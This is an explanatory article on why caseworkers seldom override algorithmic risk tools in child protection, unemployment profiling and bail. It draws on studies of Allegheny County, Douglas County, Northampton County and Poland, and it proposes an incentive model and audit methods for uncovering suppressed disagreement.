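# Why caseworkers do not override or correct predictive tools, and how to change their incentives

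## The tool, the worker and the decision to disagree

Predictive risk tools are statistical models that estimate how likely a stated outcome is in a particular case, using records an organisation already holds. Child protection agencies use them to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, employment services to predict who will stay out of work, and insurers to help handle claims. Organisations that adopt these tools usually tell staff that the tool only advises and that a person makes the final decision. That means little unless the person is willing to depart from the tool's advice when it looks wrong, and caseworkers may have reasons not to. Caseworkers here include call screeners, their supervisors, employment counsellors and insurance case managers. Disagreeing can take extra work and invite scrutiny, and a worker who has reported errors before and heard nothing back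 may see little point in doing it again.

Much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on its child maltreatment hotline in August 2016, and outside researchers have since observed and interviewed the hotline staff and analysed their decisions. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026.

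### One call

When someone such as a teacher or relative calls in a report, state staff first put it into one of two legal classes. If it alleges abuse as the statute defines it, the county must investigate, and the tool plays no part. If it alleges something like neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the county may investigate or close the report. About 82 per cent of referrals fell into this discretionary class once the tool was in place, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), a summary from the county's Department of Human Services. To screen a report in is to send it for investigation, and to screen it out is to close it without one.

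A call screener questions the caller and then looks up the people named in the report. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, reports that screeners searched the child welfare case system, a data warehouse that joins records from other public services, and public databases of court and jail records. Before the county had the tool, gathering and writing up this information took 25 to 35 minutes on average. Some screeners told the evaluators that they checked the warehouse for nearly every report, others for fewer than half. The county's case for a model starts with the difficulty of this search, since the unit makes more than 80 screening decisions a day and nobody can read and weigh a family's whole administrative history each time.

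The screener then runs the tool. For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The software converts each probability into a risk score from 1 to 20, where each step covers a twentieth of the records that the developers used to test the model, and keeps only the household's highest score. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of an invented family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The referral concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score. The screener sees only a notice that the referral comes under the "high-risk protocol", and none of the scores.

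Along with that notice, the software pre-selects "screen in" by default. The screener can still recommend screening the report out, and a supervisor, who has the recommendation, the case report and the tool's result, makes the final decision. But to screen out a high-risk referral, the supervisor has to go through a separate override process and write an explanation in a free-text box. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes this step, drawing on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool's designers intended the written explanation to make people slow down and reflect.

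Disagreeing with the tool usually involves two people, a screener who proposes it and a supervisor who has to sign off on it. Before 2016, screeners only collected information, and supervisors made the decision. If the report goes forward, an investigator from a regional office visits the family but never sees the score.

### Scores, recommendations and overrides

A risk score is a number, and a tool can show it with or without a recommendation, which is an attached action such as "investigate". Allegheny County attaches actions only at the two ends of its scale, according to the county DHS report *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024). A score of 18 to 20 defaults to screen in if at least one child in the household is under 16. A score of 1 to 12 defaults to screen out if every child is 7 or older. Supervisors may override either default, and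 the department says they "do so regularly".

The date of those cut-offs matters because the county has changed the lower one before. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that there was no low-risk default until November 2018. The county then used a narrow one, for scores below 10 where all the children were over 11, and in October 2019 adopted the wider version that the department was still describing in 2024. The paper also notes that the high-risk default is stronger, because a supervisor must explicitly approve screening out a high-risk referral but not screening in a low-risk one.

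An override is a recorded decision that departs from the tool's recommendation or default. A supervisor who screens out a referral with a score as high as 16 has not overridden the tool, because no default applied. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a recommendation, so it excludes cases like this one. Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults in the tool's early period.

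Douglas County in Colorado has a similar 20-point tool with no defaults. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the county's team meetings about 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams saw the score. Those teams looked at it after their first discussion, and had been trained that it required no particular action. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions. In Allegheny, by contrast, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool raised screen-in rates mainly among the highest-scoring referrals, which is where the default applies. Two of those three researchers built the Allegheny tool, and the two counties differ in many other ways. Still, the results fit the idea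 that a score affects decisions more when it comes with a default action.

The tool can err by flagging a case as high risk when the harm would not have occurred (a false positive) or by not flagging a case in which it did (a false negative). Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, so researchers use proxies. Rittenhouse and colleagues apply these terms to the screening decision, not the tool's flag. They count a false negative when staff screened out a report and a foster care placement followed within six months. They try two definitions of a false positive. Among discretionary referrals involving Black children after the tool's introduction, 41 per cent were false positives if the term means an investigation with no foster care placement within six months, and 20 per cent if it means an investigation that substantiated no allegation.

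This affects what a worker can mean by calling a recommendation wrong. According to the ACLU audit, removal follows less than half the time even at the highest score. If "wrong" meant "no removal will follow", a screener could reasonably bet against any high-risk default. But an investigation can do good without a removal, for instance by getting help to a family that needs it. It seems better to call a recommendation wrong when the other decision would have better served the agency's aims in that case. This definition is vaguer than one based on foster care records, but it is closer to the judgement a screener makes.

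### What the worker knows

Screeners talk to people, so they can learn things that are missing from the records the model uses. Kawakami and colleagues heard about a referral whose high score seemed to come mainly from the child's father, who had been wrongly included in the inputs. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the default. The researchers also saw screeners deal with what the office calls retaliation reports, where parents in a custody dispute repeatedly report each other. Past referrals raise the score, so these reports can push a family towards the top of the scale when nothing new has happened to the child. Scores could also be too low. In one low-scoring case, staff screened the report in because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, which was not in the model's data.

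Caseworkers in the Colorado transcripts also discounted one score because they thought it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, whereas the child was now spending nights with a new step-parent. They justified four screen-outs by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

These cases call for different repairs. The jailed father is an input error that someone can correct. The custody dispute reveals a weak predictor, because a count of past referrals gives a spiteful call the same weight as a worried one. The visiting relative is information that no database holds and only a person can supply. Since 2018 the Allegheny model has included the broad type of allegation, but a category such as "neglect" does not record a visitor. Some disagreements are about the prediction's relevance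 to the decision rather than about facts. Many Allegheny screeners base their decisions on a child's immediate safety, while the model predicts removal over two years. One supervisor gave the example of a truant aged 15 or 16 whose score is high because of records from various programmes. The prediction may be quite accurate, but the supervisor objects to letting it settle what to do about a report of truancy.

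Workers can also be mistaken, including about why a score is high. Allegheny staff believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, which is broadly right, except that the number of children has a negative weight. Colorado caseworkers attributed some high scores to parents' criminal records, which their model did not use. Eiermann and colleagues also never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team's view. These findings are a reason to treat a worker's confidence as a belief rather than a measurement, but judging whether overrides are right on average requires outcome data.

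An override in the jailed father's case spares a family an investigation. It also gives the people who maintain the tool a documented example of a bad input, which they can trace and fix before the same fault inflates another family's score. Only the second benefit depends on someone reading the explanation in the text box. The worker has to write that explanation, but the benefit goes to families the worker will probably never meet.

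If the worker lets the default stand, the family is investigated and the record shows a human agreeing with the tool, which looks like evidence that the score was sensible. The investigator who visits and finds nothing wrong cannot correct that record, because they never saw the score.

### A threshold for disagreeing

A little algebra makes it easier to see what could keep a worker from overriding. Take one worker and one recommendation, and write:

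- $q$ for the worker's probability that the recommendation is wrong
- $F$ for the cost to the worker of following it when it is wrong
- $O$ for the cost to the worker of overriding it when it was right
- $c$ for the effort of making an override
- $v$ for the value to the worker of a correct override that gets used

If the worker follows the recommendation, there is a cost only when it is wrong, so the expected cost is $qF$. If the worker overrides, the effort $c$ is certain. With probability $1-q$ the recommendation was right after all and the worker bears $O$. With probability $q$ the override is correct and the worker gains $v$. The expected cost of overriding is therefore $c + (1-q)O - qv$, and the worker overrides when this is the smaller of the two:

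$$c + (1-q)O - qv < qF$$

Moving the terms in $q$ to one side gives $O + c < q(F + O + v)$, and so

$$q > \frac{O + c}{F + O + v}$$

The right-hand side is the worker's threshold, the confidence a worker needs before disagreement is worth it. The units do not matter, since doubling all four costs and values leaves the threshold where it was. Some invented numbers:

| $F$ | $O$ | $c$ | $v$ | Threshold |
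|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the two mistakes are equally bad for the worker, who needs to be only about 55 per cent sure that a recommendation is wrong to override it. In the second, following a bad recommendation does the worker much less harm, as when everyone will blame the protocol for a needless investigation. The worker now has to be about 92 per cent sure. Between 50 and 92 per cent, the worker thinks the recommendation is probably wrong but follows it anyway, which is agreement against judgement. In the third row, making correct overrides worth 8 to the worker brings the threshold back to exactly 55 per cent, because $v$ enters the formula in the same place as $F$ and so offsets the 8-unit fall in $F$.

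The fourth and fifth rows each change one thing from the second. Removing the effort of an override lowers the threshold only to 0.83, while cutting the penalty for a mistaken override from 10 to 2 lowers it to 0.75. With other starting numbers, removing the effort could easily have the larger effect, so these results don't show that paperwork is harmless.

The last row shows how harmful it can be. With $v = 0$ the threshold is $(O + c)/(F + O)$, which reaches 1 when $c$ equals $F$ and exceeds 1 when $c$ is larger. Since no probability exceeds 1, a worker whose $c$ is at least $F$ never overrides, however sure they are. A worker who is certain that the recommendation is wrong does not risk $O$ by overriding, so the choice is only between $F$ and $c$. If the form is at least as much trouble as the mistake, the worker has no reason to fill it in. When $v$ is above zero, a worker who is certain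 overrides as long as $c$ is less than $F + v$.

$F$ and $O$ are losses to the worker, but they can include the worker's concern for the client. A screener who hates the thought of sending an investigator to a family for nothing has a larger $F$, and one who dreads leaving a child in danger has a larger $O$. Concern for the client can therefore push the decision either way.

The effort term should include everything a worker faces for any override, right or wrong, such as the typing, the conversation with a supervisor, and scrutiny of how many overrides there are regardless of whether they were correct (Allegheny's analytics staff discuss override numbers at monthly meetings). A penalty only for overrides that turn out badly belongs in $O$. The term $v$ is best read as the chance that anyone uses the override multiplied by what that use is worth to the worker. A worker who cares a great deal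 about improving the tool still has a $v$ of zero if they believe that nobody reads the text box.

The threshold also depends on whether the default is high-risk or low-risk. At the top of the Allegheny scale, following wrongly means a needless investigation and overriding wrongly may mean an injured child. At the bottom, these consequences are reversed. If a worker has $F = 2$ and $O = 10$ for a high-risk default but $F = 10$ and $O = 2$ for a low-risk one, with an effort of 1 and no value from use in both cases, the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.25. The same worker would then follow most of the high-risk defaults that looked doubtful, but override low-risk ones at about a one-in-four chance of their being wrong. An override rate that pools the two kinds of default would hide this difference.

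The formula helps sort causes, but its numbers are made up and it has not been fitted to data. It treats each decision as independent, though a fifth override in a month may well do the worker more harm than the first, and it treats the screener and the supervisor as one person. Even so, it shows why a low override rate is hard to interpret. A worker with $F = 2$, $O = 10$ and $c = 1$ has a threshold of 0.92, and so does a worker with $F = 10$, $O = 10$ and $c = 8.4$. Both will rarely override, the first because they have little to lose by going along with a mistake and the second because overriding takes far too much paperwork. A third worker with neither problem will also rarely override if the tool is hardly ever wrong.

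## Finding out whether workers are holding back disagreement

A low override rate may have any of three causes, which all look the same in the log. The tool may be good, workers may be accepting scores they think are wrong, or workers may be changing their minds because the score leads them to notice something in the records, which is what the organisation wanted the tool for.

A low override rate can also have less obvious causes. A worker with too many cases may never form a view, and so have no disagreement to hold back. Another may adjust the information they enter until the tool recommends what they wanted, which leaves nothing to override. Both probably happened in Polish job centres.

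### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014 the Polish government gave its job centres a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Jędrzej Niklas's *Poland*, published by AlgorithmWatch, reports that 2 to 5 per cent of people went into profile I, for those likely to find work soon. About two-thirds went into profile II, which had the widest choice of help. The remaining 30 per cent or so went into profile III, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

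The tool's software proposed a profile for each unemployed person by adding up points, using a formula that was not fitted to outcomes. It used 24 items. Eight, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the registration record. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview by matching the person's replies to preset answers. Ministry documents show that officials had tuned the formula to place chosen proportions of the unemployed in each profile. Even a perfectly consistent profile was therefore no evidence about anyone's chances of finding work.

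Counsellors could change the proposed profile, but they had to type a justification, and a notice highlighted in green warned them that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry could check these changes. In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors they could alter a profile when a client's attitude did not seem to match their answers. That makes an override sound more like a guard against dishonest clients than a way to correct the tool.

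According to ministry figures from 2015, counsellors altered 0.58 per cent of profilings, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had altered at least one. A later publication by the same two researchers gives a less precise figure, below 4 per cent. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many and altered 0.58 per cent of them at random, about three-quarters of counsellors would have made at least one change. The actual share was about half, which suggests that some counsellors made far more changes than others, or that they had very different numbers of cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, many offices let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit what the client expected.

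AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors altered so few decisions because most lacked the time to consider them in detail, and because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point to the written justification for a change, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. Some of their data came from an early study for Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation. That study combined statistics from 100 labour offices with interviews of officials and unemployed people (Fundacja Panoptykon, 2016).

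Counsellors who fear repercussions may go along with a profile they think is wrong. Lack of time is harder to interpret, because counsellors may have seen a mistake but had no time to write the justification, or they may never have worked out whether the profile was right. The average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Neither account includes a count of how often counsellors thought a profile was wrong, so we cannot tell how many profiles were left unchanged because of fear, lack of time or real agreement.

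Real agreement seems unlikely to explain most of the cases in which counsellors left the assigned profile unchanged. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These figures do not show that counsellors disputed individual results, because a counsellor could accept that someone belonged in profile III under the scoring rules and still object that profile III came with almost no help.

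Counsellors also used their judgement in ways that an override count would miss. The form's 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought the real obstacle was that employers did not want people without an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the score. A counsellor who shapes the answers influences the recommendation before the software displays it.

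Poland's government scrapped its profiling system after campaigners, auditors and judges exposed its faults, not because of the override rate. Caseworkers could correct individual results but had rarely done so. The Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and liable to discriminate, and the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny. On 6 June 2018 the court ruled against it on the fairly formal ground that parliament should have set out in statute what data the tool could use. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* dates the system's end to June 2019.

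Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returned to the case in *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of how well frontline staff can oversee such systems. Earlier research had mostly attributed deference to computers to the limits of human thinking. She identifies four groups of contextual factors that also shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In the Polish case, policy could include the decision to close most kinds of help to profile III, and organisation could include the caseloads and the supervisors' reactions. Professionalism could include whether counsellors think that assessing a client is their job or the computer's, and technology could include the preset answers and the green warning. An investigator can check all four before deciding that staff simply trust the computer too much.

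### Logs and prior views

An investigator can start with the logs, because the organisation already has them and reading them does not disturb anyone's work. For each case, the investigator needs the score, any default or recommendation, the worker's proposal and the final decision. The proposal matters wherever a supervisor signs off. If a screener proposes to screen out a high-risk referral and the supervisor lets the default stand, the final decision looks like agreement with the tool even though the screener openly disagreed.

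An agency can usefully calculate the override rate for each office and month, and for each worker with enough cases. A falling rate is as ambiguous as a low one. Allegheny staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they probably disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up on improving it through feedback. But the rate would also fall if the model had improved.

The logs may also show repeated runs of the tool on one case. Allegheny screeners and supervisors described leaving a family member out, noting the score, then putting the person back in to compare. They did this to learn how the tool worked, since the county deliberately told them little about it for fear that they would game it. But one participant also mentioned not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering the type of allegation if that would raise the score unfairly. Experiments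 and unreported attempts to correct a score can look much the same in the logs, so repeated runs are a reason to talk to the worker but don't prove manipulation.

The logs do not record the decision the worker would have made without the tool. To capture it, the organisation has to ask the worker for a provisional decision before the software displays the score, and store that decision so that nobody can edit it afterwards. Douglas County came close to this, because its teams discussed each referral before opening the score.

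A view recorded beforehand is still not fully independent of the tool. Staff in both counties made a game of guessing scores, and Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny workers' predictions were often accurate. A screener who expects a 19 may enter "screen in" from the start to avoid an argument later, which hides the disagreement. Writing a view down may also make workers stick to it more than they usually would. An investigator can test for this by asking for provisional decisions in a random half of cases and comparing the override rates in the two halves. Managers should not see individual answers, or workers will worry about being measured on those too.

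### Watching and asking

Observation can show what happens between a worker's first view and the final entry. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny hotline office, over two visits within two weeks. They sat with all nine screeners and two of the four supervisors while the staff worked, asking them to think aloud and saving questions until calls ended. They also interviewed all 13 participants separately, for an average of about 47 minutes each.

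One screener said that the score had never led them to change a recommendation, but researchers watched the same screener change a recommendation from screen out to screen in after seeing the score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, because the score was high. The score was not high enough to trigger the default, so there was nothing to override and no override log could have recorded the change. An interview alone would have produced the wrong answer.

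This was one person's decision, and the explanation is ambiguous. "Have to" sounds like pressure, but someone might also say it about a score they found convincing. The study as a whole was also small. The researchers observed 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and 14 decisions by supervisors. These observations are enough to establish that something happens in an office, but not how often. The participants were all volunteers from one agency, and they may have behaved differently with a researcher beside them.

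The interviews revealed motives, which are hard to observe. Some staff said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement, and gave the county's monitoring of overrides as a reason. They might not have told a manager this. The researchers worked independently of the department when analysing the data, and they omitted even the speaker's code from a few sensitive quotations. In an office this small, a colleague could easily identify "screener 4" from several remarks.

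An organisation that wants similar candour should use an interviewer from outside the chain of command. Questions about a particular recent case are likely to work better than questions about whether people trust the tool, since the screener who denied ever changing a recommendation may have been sincere. Talking to the people who receive the decisions can also help. One Allegheny supervisor said investigators had complained about referrals the supervisor had sent them under organisational pressure. The supervisor could not easily explain the reason for these referrals because investigators do not see the score.

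### Recording meetings

When staff decide in groups, recordings can capture a change of mind without relying on anyone's memory. Douglas County videotaped 52 team meetings for Eiermann and colleagues. The 41 surviving recordings cover the 207 referrals, and the transcripts show what happened in the two cases where a high score changed the decision.

One referral alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information, and the team had decided to screen it out. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously. The team reconsidered some lacerations that might have been scratches, could not rule out abuse from the report, and reversed its decision. In the other case, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, one member was no longer comfortable with this, and the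 team proposed merging the two referrals into one investigation. Both changes look more like persuasion, or at least caution, than obedience. Elsewhere in the transcripts, a team worried that a supervisor might overturn its screen-out "because of the score", which hints at pressure.

Reporting the result as two changes in 207 referrals would be misleading, because the 207 include referrals handled by teams that never saw a score. The paper also does not count the cases in which the score contradicted a team's first view, so nobody can calculate how often teams kept their view despite the score. Eiermann and colleagues cite the wider randomised trial in the county, which found that teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. The score may therefore have had more influence than the two visible reversals suggest.

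The Douglas County teams had nothing to override because there were no default decisions, though supervisors could review their decisions afterwards. The paper does not mention any monitoring of how often teams departed from the score, or any rule requiring them to justify doing so, but either may have existed.

Comparing two sites can't establish whether the Colorado teams held to their own views because nobody was counting, as the sites also differed in other ways, any of which could matter. The Colorado teams decided by consensus, had already formed a view when they opened the score, and were new to the tool. Allegheny's screeners each worked with a supervisor, had used their tool for about five years, and faced a default at the top of the scale.

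Confidential interviews gave Allegheny staff a chance to admit private doubts, whereas the Colorado recordings contain only what people said in front of colleagues and a camera. One caseworker remarked, "This is why they're watching us." The transcripts would not show whether someone disagreed with the group but kept quiet. The recordings also date from early in the tool's use, before the pandemic moved the meetings online, and the county has since updated the tool.

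### An audit of 400 referrals

An organisation can combine several of these methods without much equipment. Suppose that an invented county, A, has a default like Allegheny's and audits 400 high-score referrals. Screeners record a provisional decision on each referral before seeing the score. They decide to screen in 340, which matches the default, and to screen out the other 60. They eventually override the default in 12 cases, all among those 60. County B also has 400 high-score referrals and 12 overrides, but its screeners initially disagreed with the tool in only 12 cases.

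| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| High-score referrals | 400 | 400 |
| Prior view differs from the tool | 60 | 12 |
| Overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Disagreements that vanished | 48 | 0 |

The two counties have the same override rate, so a manager who looks only at that rate would miss the difference between them. In County A, workers dropped 48 of their 60 disagreements (80 per cent) between the provisional decision and the final one.

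That isn't necessarily bad. A screener who thought a report was minor may see a high score, look again at the family's records and find a good reason to investigate. To find out whether this happened, County A needs to have someone outside the management line ask the screener in confidence, within a day or so of each of these decisions: "When the decision became final, which did you think was better for this referral, screening it in or screening it out?" Asking whether they felt pressured would suggest an answer. The interviewer should ask the same question about some of the other 352 referrals, so that being asked doesn't identify a screener as someone who gave way.

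Suppose that in 20 of the 48 cases the screener had been persuaded that screening in was better. In 22 cases the screener still thought the county should have screened the report out, and so had agreed against their own judgement. In the last 6 the screener was unsure. Adding the 12 overrides to the 22 gives 34 cases in which the screener believed at the moment of decision that the recommendation was wrong. The county departed from the recommendation in 12 of those 34 cases, or 35 per cent. This figure is much closer to what the investigator wants to know than the 3 per cent or the 80 per cent.

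The same logs would lead to a different diagnosis if the screeners had given different answers. If 44 of the 48 had been persuaded, 2 still disagreed and 2 were unsure, screeners would have overridden 12 of the 14 recommendations they thought wrong, or 86 per cent, even though the county's override rate would still be 3 per cent. The county would have little reason to change anyone's incentives, but it would be worth checking whether the recommendations that persuaded screeners were correct.

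In the 22 cases, the interviewer should also ask why the default stayed in place. One screener may have worried about the override count, another may not have wanted to fill in the form, and a third may have proposed an override that the supervisor refused. The final decision would not show the disagreement in any of these cases, but each needs a different remedy, and the third screener did speak up.

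Missing answers can make the count of disagreements very uncertain. If screeners answer for only 30 of the 48 cases and disagree in 14 of those, the true number could be anywhere from 14 to 32. The screeners most afraid of scrutiny may be the least willing to reply, so it would be unwise to assume that the unanswered cases resemble the others. Spread over nine screeners, 48 cases is only about five each, which is too few to say much about any one person and also puts their anonymity at risk.

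The interviewer can also ask how sure the screener was, after seeing the score, that the recommendation was wrong. The answers give a rough estimate of how sure screeners must be before they override. If those who were 70 or 80 per cent sure mostly let the default stand and those who were 95 per cent sure mostly overrode it, the threshold is probably between 80 and 95 per cent. Stated percentages are crude, but a county that repeats the audit after changing a rule can see whether screeners have begun to override when they are less sure.

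## Deciding how much disagreement to want

In the invented County A, screeners believed that 34 recommendations were wrong, and the county overrode 12 of them. Before trying to raise that share, the county needs to know whether the screeners were right. If most of their doubts were mistaken, the county is better off not having overridden the other 22.

The evidence on whether overrides improve decisions is mixed. During a software fault in Allegheny County, screeners often made better decisions than they would have by following the scores they were shown. In a study of bail, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

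### A fault in the Allegheny scores

The first version of the Allegheny tool used two models, one to predict a child's removal from home and the other to predict another referral to the hotline. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral. A removal score of 18 or more triggered the default to screen in, which the county called "mandatory" even though a supervisor could override it.

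Some time after the launch, it emerged that live database queries had been returning zeros for some of the models' inputs when the true values were not zero, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. Other inputs were wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as staff later naming a different person as the perpetrator. Most of the scores screeners saw were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high.

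No agency could ethically show staff false scores as an experiment, so the fault was a rare chance to see how they would respond. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the models should have produced, using 11,802 referrals that staff were free to screen in or out. Staff overrode the mandatory flag by screening out 34 per cent of all the referrals that carried it, and 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

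The contrast was much sharper when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag were screened in at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

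The outcomes of the investigations support the screeners. Among investigated referrals in that 11 to 15 band, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners managed this because they could still look up the family's records, which had the correct values, and because they had learned the job before there was a score. It is an open question whether people hired since then would do as well.

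This is good evidence that staff can protect families from a broken tool, but weaker evidence that they improve on a working one, because the benchmark is the same model with its inputs repaired. A screener who ignored the score and just read the records would also have done well on this test. The screeners did pay some attention to the score, since the screen-in rate for referrals that deserved the flag rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after. But they may have screened in many of the low-scoring children without suspecting that a score was wrong.

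### The racial gap with and without staff

Another way to judge disagreement is to ask what would have happened if nobody had disagreed. A team of researchers did this for Allegheny County in 2022, looking at race. Shortly before their paper came out, county staff told them that the variable they had used to identify children contained errors, and then sent them a new dataset. The researchers reran everything and published the results as Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new figures for discretionary referrals are:

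| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The original analysis had put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it, so the main finding held. The new data did, however, reverse the finding on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent, measured against the outcomes the tool predicts. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate, which seems right given that the answer changed with the dataset.

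The hypothetical rule in the last row screens in every child in the tool's high-risk band, so more children of both races would be investigated than under staff decisions. That increase does not seem to account for the wider gap. A much stricter rule, which screened in only the children with a mandatory flag, would have led to far fewer investigations than staff decisions did, but it would still have reached 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

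Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this exercise is "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to run without people. They are right that the county never considered such a policy. The exercise is still relevant to what staff contribute by disagreeing with the tool, but only partly relevant to overrides, because many referrals in the high-risk band had no default to override.

A narrower racial gap also doesn't mean that decisions were better. Staff who screened referrals by tossing a coin would have almost no racial gap, but they would leave many children in danger. We would need the accuracy comparison to know whether staff were right to disagree with the tool, and that comparison was inconclusive.

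### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention, and judges often override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10 per cent did better.

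Such a study is difficult because, when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a new offence. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues describe how they get round it in a 2023 working paper.

If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, the algorithm could release the same share by choosing those with the lowest scores. Comparing the two at the same release rate shows whether the judge picks the right people to release, without making a judge look worse merely for being more lenient or stricter than the algorithm.

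The judge's own misconduct rate is in the records. The algorithm's has to come from an estimate, because some of those low-scoring defendants went to jail. Here it helps that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose that judges who release 90 per cent of the low-scoring group see misconduct in 12 per cent of those they release, and that judges who release 95 per cent see it in 13 per cent. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) The effect of judge $j$'s discretion is then

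$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated rate for the algorithm at the same release rate. If the judge's own rate is 16 per cent, discretion has added 2 percentage points of misconduct.

This assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges. Other ways of drawing it gave similar results, including one that stops at the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest. In the real data, discretion added an average of 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, or 15 per cent of the mean rate. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

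In the 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges also widened the racial disparity in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the stronger judges generally narrowed it. This counts against the possible defence that the weaker judges were giving up some accuracy to treat defendants of different races more equally.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar years of experience, although the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Ranking judges by override rate would therefore not have helped a court decide which ones to encourage.

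### What the field studies measure

Several recent studies compare child welfare decisions made with and without a score, where staff keep their discretion. These studies measure the effect of showing a score, not the quality of overrides. A score could improve an agency's decisions overall even if every override made things worse, because the gains from cases where staff followed the score could outweigh the losses from overrides.

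The newest randomised trial took place in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, chance determined whether supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no sign that racial disparities had widened. This suggests that supervisors used the score well, but the trial does not show whether they were right when they set it aside.

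In a large county in the western United States, screening teams could see a score in morning meetings but, for technical reasons, not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) analyzed about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each a child named on a referral. They report that access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of the remaining cases to a gentler form of assessment. The effects were small and faded with time, even though teams seemed to consult the score more often.

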